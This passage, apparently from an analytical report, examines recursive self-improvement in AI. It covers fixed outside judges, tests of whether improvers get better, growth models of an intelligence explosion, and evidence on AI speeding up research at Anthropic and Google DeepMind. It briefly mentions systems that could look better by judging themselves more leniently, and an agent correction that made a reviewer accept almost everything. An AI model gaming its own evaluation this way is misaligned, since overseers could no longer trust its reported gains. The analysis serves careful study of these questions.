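| Third | 70 | 95 | 82.5 |

Each of the program's two changes was an improvement by the new standard and a decline by the original one. Asking the program which standard is right doesn't help, because the first version would reject the third, while the third would approve of replacing the first.

A Gödel machine avoids this by changing its utility function only when the change scores higher under the old one. A simpler protection is a judge that the system can't alter. AIDE² allowed rewrites to change how an agent chose among its own solutions, but kept the rule for accepting rewrites fixed. In MASS, the same two outside models judged every generation, so a version could not look better merely because it judged itself more leniently.

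A fixed outside judge can show whether later versions do better by its standard, but not whether that standard is a good one. The summary program's users may have wanted shorter summaries, in which case the original goal was wrong. A judge that never changes also gives an improver more time to find its flaws, just as a longer search might have found more loopholes in the rules of Eurisko's tournament.

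People will therefore sometimes have good reasons to revise the standard. When they do, they should score both the old and new versions under both standards. For the summary program, that would show a gain of 27.5 points by the new standard and a loss of 20 by the original. The people who use the summaries can then decide whether the gain was worth the loss.

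## Testing whether the improver itself got better

AIDE²'s main run improved task performance, but it could not show that the improver itself got better, because the same production agent wrote every rewrite. Showing that requires a direct comparison like the one for MetaRSI, in which an old and a new improver start from the same system with the same budget.

If G(I, a) is the gain that improver I achieves from starting system a, the quantity to estimate is

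ΔG = G(new improver, a) − G(old improver, a)

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) asks for this difference across independent runs or groups of tasks, with its uncertainty and the resources each side actually used. It also warns that a new improver may work only with the system it developed alongside. Suppose the four possible pairings gave these gains:

| Starting system | Old improver | New improver |
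|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 points | 3 points |
| Updated | 2 points | 6 points |

The new improver is 4 points better on the updated system but 2 points worse on the original. A developer who tested only the updated system would miss that the advantage doesn't extend to the original.

If each improver gathers its own training examples, the new one may outperform the old one because it happened to find better examples. Giving both the same examples prevents this, but then the test can't measure any real skill at finding good ones, so a thorough assessor would run the test both ways.

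Few studies go this far. Besides the four direct comparisons already mentioned, Chen and colleagues found seven studies that compared a changing improver with a frozen one over a whole run, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablation did.

### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues, who developed AIDE², attempted to compare the discovered agents directly with the agent that discovered them. They reasoned that self-improvement can turn diminishing returns into accelerating ones only if the discovered agents are better at driving the process. They call the comparison an *ignition test*, and would promote a discovered agent to the outer loop only if it passed.

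Every run in the test started by rewriting the research agent that AIDE² had accepted at step 47. In one arm, a copy of that agent did the rewriting. In the other, Weco's production agent did it, as in the main run.

| | Discovered agent rewrites | Production agent rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 3 | 3 |
| Steps per run | 50 | 50 |
| Mean final grade | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Steps until the mean reached its final region | about 20 | about 40 |

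Srikanth and colleagues judge the result inconclusive. They claim only that the discovered agent was not obviously worse, not that it is faster or that either agent is the better improver.

That reading is right. If the two agents were equally good, all three runs in a given arm would still finish above all three in the other 1 time in 20, so even that result would have been modest evidence. The difference in speed is weaker evidence still, because each arm's "final region" depends on where that arm happened to finish. It is a good reason to run another test that fixes a target grade in advance and counts the steps each arm needs to reach it.

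A conclusive test would need many more runs. By a standard calculation, three runs per arm have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about three times the standard deviation between runs. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation with the same probability takes about 17 runs per arm. At the main run's pace, 50 steps take about four days, so 34 runs would take about 136 days in total, though they could run in parallel. Srikanth and colleagues add that each run's final agent would have to be tested on the outside benchmarks, and they consider the total cost prohibitive. The benchmarks are needed because a run's final grade is the highest of dozens of noisy scores.

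A third arm would also help, with AIDE²'s original, pared-down agent doing the rewriting. The production agent is a strong baseline, so the new agent could tie with it whether it is a much better improver than the original agent or no better at all. A single win would show only that the improver got better once, so the developers would have to repeat the test with the winner's successors to show that gains build on each other.

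### STOP's score for an improver

The same comparison is much cheaper when each trial takes minutes. STOP scores an improver by the average quality of the solutions it produces:

score(I) = average over tasks of u(I(u, s, L))

Here s is a starting solution, u is the function that scores solutions, and L is the language model. Every improver starts from the same s, so subtracting the score of s gives each improver's gain. Zelikman and colleagues report the scores for all five problems in their transfer test, and the table shows the gains in percentage points.

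| Problem | Original improver | Rewritten improver |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Parity without noise | 9.3 | 31.7 |
| Maxcut (splitting a network in two) | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| String grid distance (a contest problem) | 0.4 | 12.8 |
| Quadratic assignment | 0.2 | 1.7 |

The rewritten improver did better than the original on every problem, which is good evidence that the improver itself got better. The original had achieved almost nothing on two of the problems.

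However, the score measures only how well the improver does in a single round of work on ordinary problems, not how well it rewrites improvers. Zelikman and colleagues note that a run can therefore get worse from one round to the next.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

*Darwin Gödel Machine* makes a similar assumption, that an agent that codes better should also be better at improving itself, because self-modification is a coding task. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, which describes a successor system, found that an agent with a high benchmark score may produce weaker descendants than an agent with a mediocre score.

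The successor therefore scores an agent by its *clade*, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The score, called clade metaproductivity, combines the descendants' benchmark results. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains how the program uses this score to choose which agent to modify next. For each agent, the program randomly draws a plausible success rate for the clade, given the results so far, and favours the agent with the highest draw. If a clade has solved 60 of 100 tasks, the draws mostly fall between 50% and 69%. If it has solved 3 of 4, they mostly fall between about 28% and 95%, so an agent whose clade has had few tests can still be chosen. On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the program outperformed earlier methods while using less processor time.

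The clade score, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, is a sensible way to direct a search because it lets a change survive even if it helps only after several generations. University of Cambridge's *Who Evaluates the Evaluator* (2026) describes a program that adopts the score for that reason. The score is less suitable as evidence that the improver itself got better. Suppose one agent solves 50% of tasks and its descendants average 52%, while another solves 20% and its descendants average 45%. The clade score is higher for the first agent, although the second agent's line improved far more. Descendants inherit both their ancestor's code and its skill at editing, and the two effects can be separated only if the agents being compared each modify the same starting system.

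The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true clade score would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. But the program can only estimate that score from the descendants it has already produced.

### Editing the rewriting routine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed routine written by people decides what each rewrite should try to improve. *Hyperagents* removes this restriction. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a *task agent* that does the work and a *meta agent* that rewrites the whole program, including itself.

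Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents develop on the two jobs described earlier, paper prediction and robot rewards. They then took one hyperagent from each of five runs and moved it to a job it had never seen, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grader. Their measure, improvement@50, is the best grader's held-out score minus the starting grader's. Each figure is a median of five runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

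| What came from the earlier runs | Improvement after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| The task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| The meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

Comparing the first and third rows tests the improver directly, because only the meta agent differs, while the starting task agent and the number of attempts are the same. The difference in results is the clearest improver gain among these systems, and it carried over to a new kind of work. The meta agents had learned in earlier runs to log each version's scores and keep notes on what had gone wrong. According to one note, a correction had made a paper reviewer accept almost everything. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for the first two jobs achieved nothing on the third.

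The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting grader scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and most of the original meta agents never fixed this. Some of the 0.620 therefore reflects whether the meta agents fixed the format. The test also equalised the number of attempts, but attempts can differ in cost.

A longer experiment supports this caution. Zhang and colleagues gave hyperagents 200 attempts at the grading job and let them keep rewriting their own meta agents. Those that started from the earlier runs reached 0.640, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave a large head start, but there is little sign that it led to a higher final score. Zhang and colleagues think the result supports the possibility that improvements compound, but they also say that their experiments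 don't establish self-accelerating improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* reaches the same conclusion about the field as a whole.

### When gains build on one another

If a gain of g makes further gains of k × g possible, and each of those does the same, the total is

g + kg + k²g + k³g + … = g/(1 − k)

when k is below 1. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as the main issue in the debate over an intelligence explosion. He calls it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a mind gets back when it puts its improved abilities into improving itself again.

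If the first gain is 10 points and k = 0.5, the later gains are 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and the total approaches 20. With k = 0.9, the later gains are 9, 8.1, 7.3 and so on, and the total approaches 100. Both processes are self-improving, but their total gains are limited. The improver gains of 4, 2 and 1 in the earlier example correspond to k = 0.5, so they could never add up to more than 8.

Early results are weak evidence of whether the total will level off or keep growing. After five rounds, it is 41 points with k = 0.9 and 50 with k = 1. A noisy benchmark could easily fail to separate these, even though the first total will never exceed 100 and the second will grow without limit. A small change in k also matters more the closer k is to 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the limit from 20 to 22, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 raises it from 100 to 200.

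Nuclear reactors follow the same arithmetic, with k as the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. At k = 0.999, one fission leads to about 1,000 in all, and at 1.001 the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. In a reactor, k depends mainly on the design and the fuel, and it hardly changes as the neutrons multiply. But each step of self-improvement changes the system that does the improving and uses up a discovery, so k can rise or fall. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* defines its own version of k as a local quantity that compares the extra research productivity from an improvement with the growing difficulty of finding the next one. By that account, runaway improvement begins when the gain in productivity outweighs the added difficulty, whatever the system's level of intelligence.

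The series also leaves out how long each round takes. If k is exactly 1 but every round takes twice as long as the one before, the total still grows without limit, but progress eventually becomes very slow.

### Returns to software research

Economists have a version that does include time. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A halves the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. Let L be the amount of research effort. In a standard model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, the yearly improvement in A is

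L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ describes how strongly improvement depends on effort. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort produces twice the improvement. β describes how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out. Dividing the rate of improvement by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β).

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much of it. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to

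A^(λ−β)

Progress speeds up as A rises only if λ is greater than β (λ/β > 1). With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, each doubling of A takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 50 months, so the model must break down before then. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 32% longer than the last. Fully automating research is therefore not enough for an explosion, contrary to what Good thought.

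Economists can estimate λ/β without knowing λ or β separately. If software efficiency (A) has grown at a steady rate, the extra research effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) take software efficiency and research effort to have both tripled every year, which gives a ratio of 1, exactly on the boundary.

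They also drop the assumption that research effort rises in step with A. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. Acceleration can sustain itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

(λ/β) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained from algorithms) > 1

The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Past models suggest that the last term is about 6.5, so tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the index. If λ/β = 1, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

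Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9%. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. AI gave engineers no clear speedup then, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold one. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold speedup is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold speedup. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The fourfold figure also comes from a survey published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

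The feedback then has a strength of about 0.6, below the required threshold of 1. This number works like k in the series, so a constant 0.6 would multiply the long-run growth from adding staff and chips by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. Feedback can therefore matter a great deal even below the threshold.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates, and the table shows what their formula gives for each, with research effort still tripling every year.

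| Yearly growth in software efficiency | λ/β | Strength of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (early training stage, small models) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times (early training stage, largest models) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 times (early training stage, the value used) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

With the highest estimate, the feedback is already strong enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than the model assumes, which would lower λ/β. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists, call the calibration "very loose" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note published that month by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. They could not rule out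 a long and rapid acceleration. According to the paper, the middle term is probably also rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

An acceleration could also be temporary. If AI can improve only one of two processes that training needs, the other soon takes up nearly all the resources and limits further gains, just as slow experiments limit the gain from faster thinking. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low fruit. The harvest speeds up at first, then slows when only the high fruit is left. AI might also get rapidly better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as fast at most other work.

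### The dispute over computation

The most disputed possible bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, and a company that suddenly had a hundred times as many AI researchers would not have a hundred times as many chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other work.

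How much this matters depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits total research effort. The table shows how much total research effort rises if labour grows while computing stays the same, using a standard formula in which the two start out equally important.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 2 |
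|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 30 times |

If σ is 0.5, no number of AI researchers can do more than double research effort. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ from 2014 to 2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Using their baseline model, they estimated that labour can replace computing fairly easily. Using a second model, which assumes that experiments must grow along with the largest AI models, they estimated that it can't. The data were not enough to determine which model is right.

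Other evidence suggests that the benefit of new algorithms depends on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much past progress in algorithms helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case, if a company stopped adding computing power for training, better algorithms would soon stop helping. But researchers may have found algorithms like these because they expected to have more computing power every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that help without additional computing power, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

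Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are less worried about bottlenecks. They add a second feedback loop, in which AI raises economic output and the extra output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead to a singularity, where growth has no limit, within six years. This result holds despite bottlenecks if further tasks are automated fast enough. Much of the dispute remains open because those who expect a bottleneck doubt that the remaining tasks, such as running experiments and building chip factories, will be automated so quickly.

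Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which a company gives its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both. The answers could show which input managers think they lack, but they would be a poor guide to the effect of a hundredfold increase. At twice the labour, the table's two columns differ by only 1.3 to 1.5, and few managers could estimate their own progress that precisely.

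## Judging claims about a whole laboratory

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use their AI models to help build the next ones. Nobody can restore such a company to an earlier state and run it again with its improver frozen, as a developer can with a program, so an assessor has to rely on indirect evidence. That evidence ranges from counts of code, which show very little, to measurements of how fast the company's models improve.

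### Counting code

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how much of the company's work its model Claude now does. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its own software, Fortune (2026) reported. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic's coding agent launched in February 2025, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Maker's Code*.

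The share of a laboratory's code that AI writes doesn't show how fast the laboratory works. Compilers have written nearly all machine code for decades, and nobody concludes from this that they do most of the work of software companies. OpenAI's hundredfold rise in the share of research computing devoted to internal coding has the same weakness, because it measures how much the company uses AI, not what it gets from it.

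Anthropic's other figure is closer to a measure of speed. The company's typical engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021 to 2025. Anthropic cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that it still implies a large gain. He finds that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive in every standard economic model he tried, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him.

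A simple formula shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a researcher's output is

code^a × (other work)^(1−a)

where a is the weight of coding in research. Eight times the code with the same amount of other work then multiplies output by 8^a. That is 2.8 if a is one half, but only 1.5 if a is one fifth. If Claude also takes twice as many lines as a person to do the same job, the eightfold rise is really a fourfold one, and the two results fall to 2 and 1.3.

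### Asking the staff

Surveys cover the whole job, including the parts that aren't code. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI tools had made them three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. METR had expected the estimate for speed to be higher. Someone who uses AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take is much faster, but may have needed only one chart.

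The fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported can also be interpreted in several ways. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a demanding interpretation, in which AI helps the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. It describes a gain of that size as very unlikely. An engineer who reported a fourfold speedup may have been thinking only of writing code.

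By October 2026 the number had grown. In informal Slack polls, where Anthropic's staff voted with emoji, the average answer was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR treated this as very loose evidence. It had already judged an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because its own research (2026) had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Respondents have to compare their work with what they would have done without AI, and few of them have worked without it recently.

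### Testing research skill

A company can give its models research tasks instead of relying on opinion. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded 76% of the time on Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

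These are large gains in skills that AI research uses. But the figure of 52 measures the speed of one small program after the model had worked on it, not how much the company sped up.

Anthropic also tested judgement, using real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It gave a model each session up to the point where the researcher took a wrong turn, and a separate Claude model judged whether the researcher or the AI had proposed the better next step. The judge chose Mythos Preview's step 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

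The rise from 51% to 64% is informative, since both models faced the same kind of comparison. The 64% alone is not evidence that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the test used moments when the researcher was known to have gone wrong. This is the selection problem from the brain-training example, where the company recruited people with low scores. A fair comparison would use moments picked at random. The judge is also a model related to Mythos Preview, so some blind grading by people would help.

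Tests of skill tend to have clear answers, unlike much real work. One of METR's *Notes* from March 2026 found that when recent AI agents write repairs that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests, project maintainers would refuse to merge roughly half of them. Tests also stop registering gains as they saturate, and Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests had begun to do so by August.

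### Trials with developers

A randomised trial can measure what AI adds to people's work without relying on their opinion. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

The 19% was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is weak evidence about current ones. The developers' misjudgment matters more for judging a laboratory, because they were wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size, even though they had just done the work. Later surveys are not necessarily as wrong, and a twelvefold effect would be harder to misjudge than a small one.

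METR then began a second trial to see how things had changed. METR considers the data too compromised to give a reliable figure, though some people have cited the trial as proof of an 18% productivity gain (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even as part of a control group. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026).

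Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 10%, while the true saving is 22%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably too low.

METR has looked for substitutes. Amy Deng studied 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set an upper limit on the gain. The result can only be an upper limit because people also give AI work they would otherwise have skipped.

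Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how quickly individuals finish tasks. The company's progress also depends on how long experiments wait for chips. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of two days may still wait a week to run.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a laboratory is how fast its models improve. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw the scores of unreleased models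 but did not ask to try the models.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

The measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, to track progress on benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

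The interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Putting many benchmarks on one scale requires an assumption about how the difficulty of their tasks is distributed. When METR varied such choices, the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The evidence therefore doesn't justify treating 1.5 as the lowest plausible value.

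When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR says this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on "well-specified tasks", meaning those that a program or another model can grade. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

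### From faster scores to AI as the cause

Getting from the benchmark scores to the claim that Anthropic's AI is speeding up Anthropic takes four steps:

1. The scores have been rising faster since late 2025, and not just once.
2. The faster rise reflects a faster gain in ability.
3. Other changes at the company don't explain it.
4. AI's help accounts for what is left.

**A lasting change or a single jump.** Mythos Preview scored far above earlier models, and one big jump can look like a steeper slope. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the model was simply larger than the Opus models before it, so the pace might fall back. Later unreleased models are evidence against this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*,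 replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. Progress has sped up on either reading, but how much depends on which models are included.

**Scores and ability.** The link between benchmark scores and performance on open-ended work is uncertain, as METR says. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes the top of the scale less reliable. The jump in Mythos's scores may partly reflect tuning to Anthropic's internal benchmarks, although METR's second explanation for the 1.4 figure suggests the opposite. Testing every company's models on tasks no developer had seen would help settle this.

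METR is confident that it can exclude one other possible cause of the acceleration, faster growth in the computing power used for training. More computing power makes better models, but Anthropic's was already growing before October 2025 and contributed to the earlier pace, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up enough. METR had the internal figures and found that this was not the explanation. The figures are not public, so outsiders have to take METR's word for it, but the check is fairly simple for someone who has the data.

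Hiring is harder to exclude. Two researchers gave different explanations, and both could easily be right. One told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. The other said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas.

The training method may also have changed. The slope of Anthropic's scores roughly doubled in late 2025. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's scores had a very similar acceleration in 2024, when their slope also roughly doubled. That year OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Nobody credited OpenAI's acceleration to coding agents, which were not yet good enough to have caused it. Perhaps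 Anthropic made the same change in training later.

This is the most serious rival explanation, because it explains the timing at both companies with one cause. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, also found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. The fourth, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Much of METR's account is compatible with this explanation, since METR suspects that much of the initial speed-up in late 2025 had other causes and that AI became the main cause later. But if coding agents are now the main cause, OpenAI's slope should rise a second time, because OpenAI also has strong agents. So far, nostalgebraist finds only one rise.

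Computing for experiments is a separate matter from computing for training. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing, since otherwise their ideas would wait in a queue. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45

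and concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is then below 50%. The arithmetic is easy to follow if both inputs grow by the same extra factor. Labour then accounts for 55% of the effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

Tadepalli infers the extra computing from Anthropic's incentives. That inference justifies asking for the figures, but it is not yet a finding. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, a check that might have helped answer the question.

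Even complete figures would not settle how much of a laboratory's progress is due to AI. Suppose labour and computing for experiments both double, and progress doubles as a result. Without the extra labour, progress would have risen only 1.37 times, so labour seems responsible for 63% of the gain. Without the extra computing, it would have risen 1.46 times, so computing seems responsible for 54%. The shares add up to 117% because each input makes the other more useful. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, someone could reasonably credit AI with nearly all of the gain. A claim that progress is "80% due to AI" therefore means little until the speaker says what would have happened without AI, including how many chips the company would have bought.

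**What is left for AI.** The 80% is METR's subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. Most of the reasoning behind the estimate is missing from the public version, because Anthropic was allowed to redact anything not already public. METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That may well be true, but readers can't examine the 80% as they can the 1.9. METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the people who saw it were unsure.

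*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) checks the estimate for consistency. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She reasons that models improve through more training computing and better algorithms. If computing keeps growing at the same rate and progress doubles, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast, so she assumes 2 to 3 times. Progress in algorithms depends on labour and on computing for experiments. If these are equally important, it rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must be worth 4 to 9 times as much. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so she raises her estimate to perhaps 10 times today. This is close to the 12 times in the Slack polls.

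The match doesn't confirm that AI helps researchers as much as her calculation requires. She assumed that this help caused the acceleration and worked out how large it would have to be, and the poll recorded only impressions. More computing for experiments would also reduce the labour required. If computing doubled along with labour, doubling progress in algorithms would take only twice the labour instead of four times. Someone who finds a tenfold gain in labour implausible therefore has reason to doubt the 80% or look for more computing, but not to doubt the acceleration itself.

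Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that anyone who doubts that AI drove the faster progress needs another explanation for it, such as reinforcement learning having made progress easier. That would be evidence about the returns to research, but not of self-improvement.

On this evidence, Anthropic's progress on gradable tasks has likely accelerated, and AI likely contributed a good deal, though it is still unclear whether AI contributed most of it. AI contributes mainly by helping human researchers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

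### Why the companies' accounts differ

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and to organisational investment.

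Several of the published figures compare the present with different things.

| Claim | Faster than what? | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on its engineers' code | Code per engineer in 2021–2025 | 8 times |
| Anthropic's staff in October | Their own work without AI | About 12 times |
| Anthropic's August risk report | Its research without AI | Less than 2 times |
| METR on Anthropic | Anthropic's progress from March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |
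| Google DeepMind in October | Its own earlier trend | No significant change |

Anthropic's "less than 2" and METR's "about 2" could both be true. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the rise, then without AI the pace would be 1.2. Progress would then be 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would be without AI. Counting any help that AI gave before October 2025 would raise this figure. METR did think that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration, so the two also disagree somewhat about the facts, but less than their headline figures suggest.

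The figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind may differ because each comes from the company's own index, with its own starting date. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much such choices can matter within a single company. The difference could also be real, since the companies have different models, staff and training methods, and one could have sped up while the other did not. An outside group could settle much of the question by scoring both companies' models, including unreleased ones, on one index over the same dates.

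Google DeepMind's later statement is harder to reconcile with its October report. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He meant AI that helps researchers design, train and debug its successors. He did not claim that the loop runs by itself (Faisal, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, 2026). By the definitions used here, this is AI assistance. It could include improver gains, but nothing in the interview shows that such gains are leading to further ones.

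Part of the conflict is again that the claims are about different measures. AI can be a major factor in progress even when progress does not speed up. Suppose a laboratory gains 10 points a year, and the easy ideas run out, so that its staff alone would now gain only 6. If AI supplies the other 4, the laboratory still gains 10 points a year, and AI is responsible for 40% of them. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster launch schedule, with four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. A company can release variants more often without its best model improving any faster.

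The company and its chief have explained Gemini 4's quality differently, which reflects either a disagreement about facts or a change of mind. In October the company attributed Argon's above-trend score to computing and organisation. In November its chief named self-improvement as a major factor in the gains of the same family of models. All of these could have contributed, but the company didn't mention self-improvement in October. It could clear this up by publishing its index month by month, along with its computing and staff numbers.

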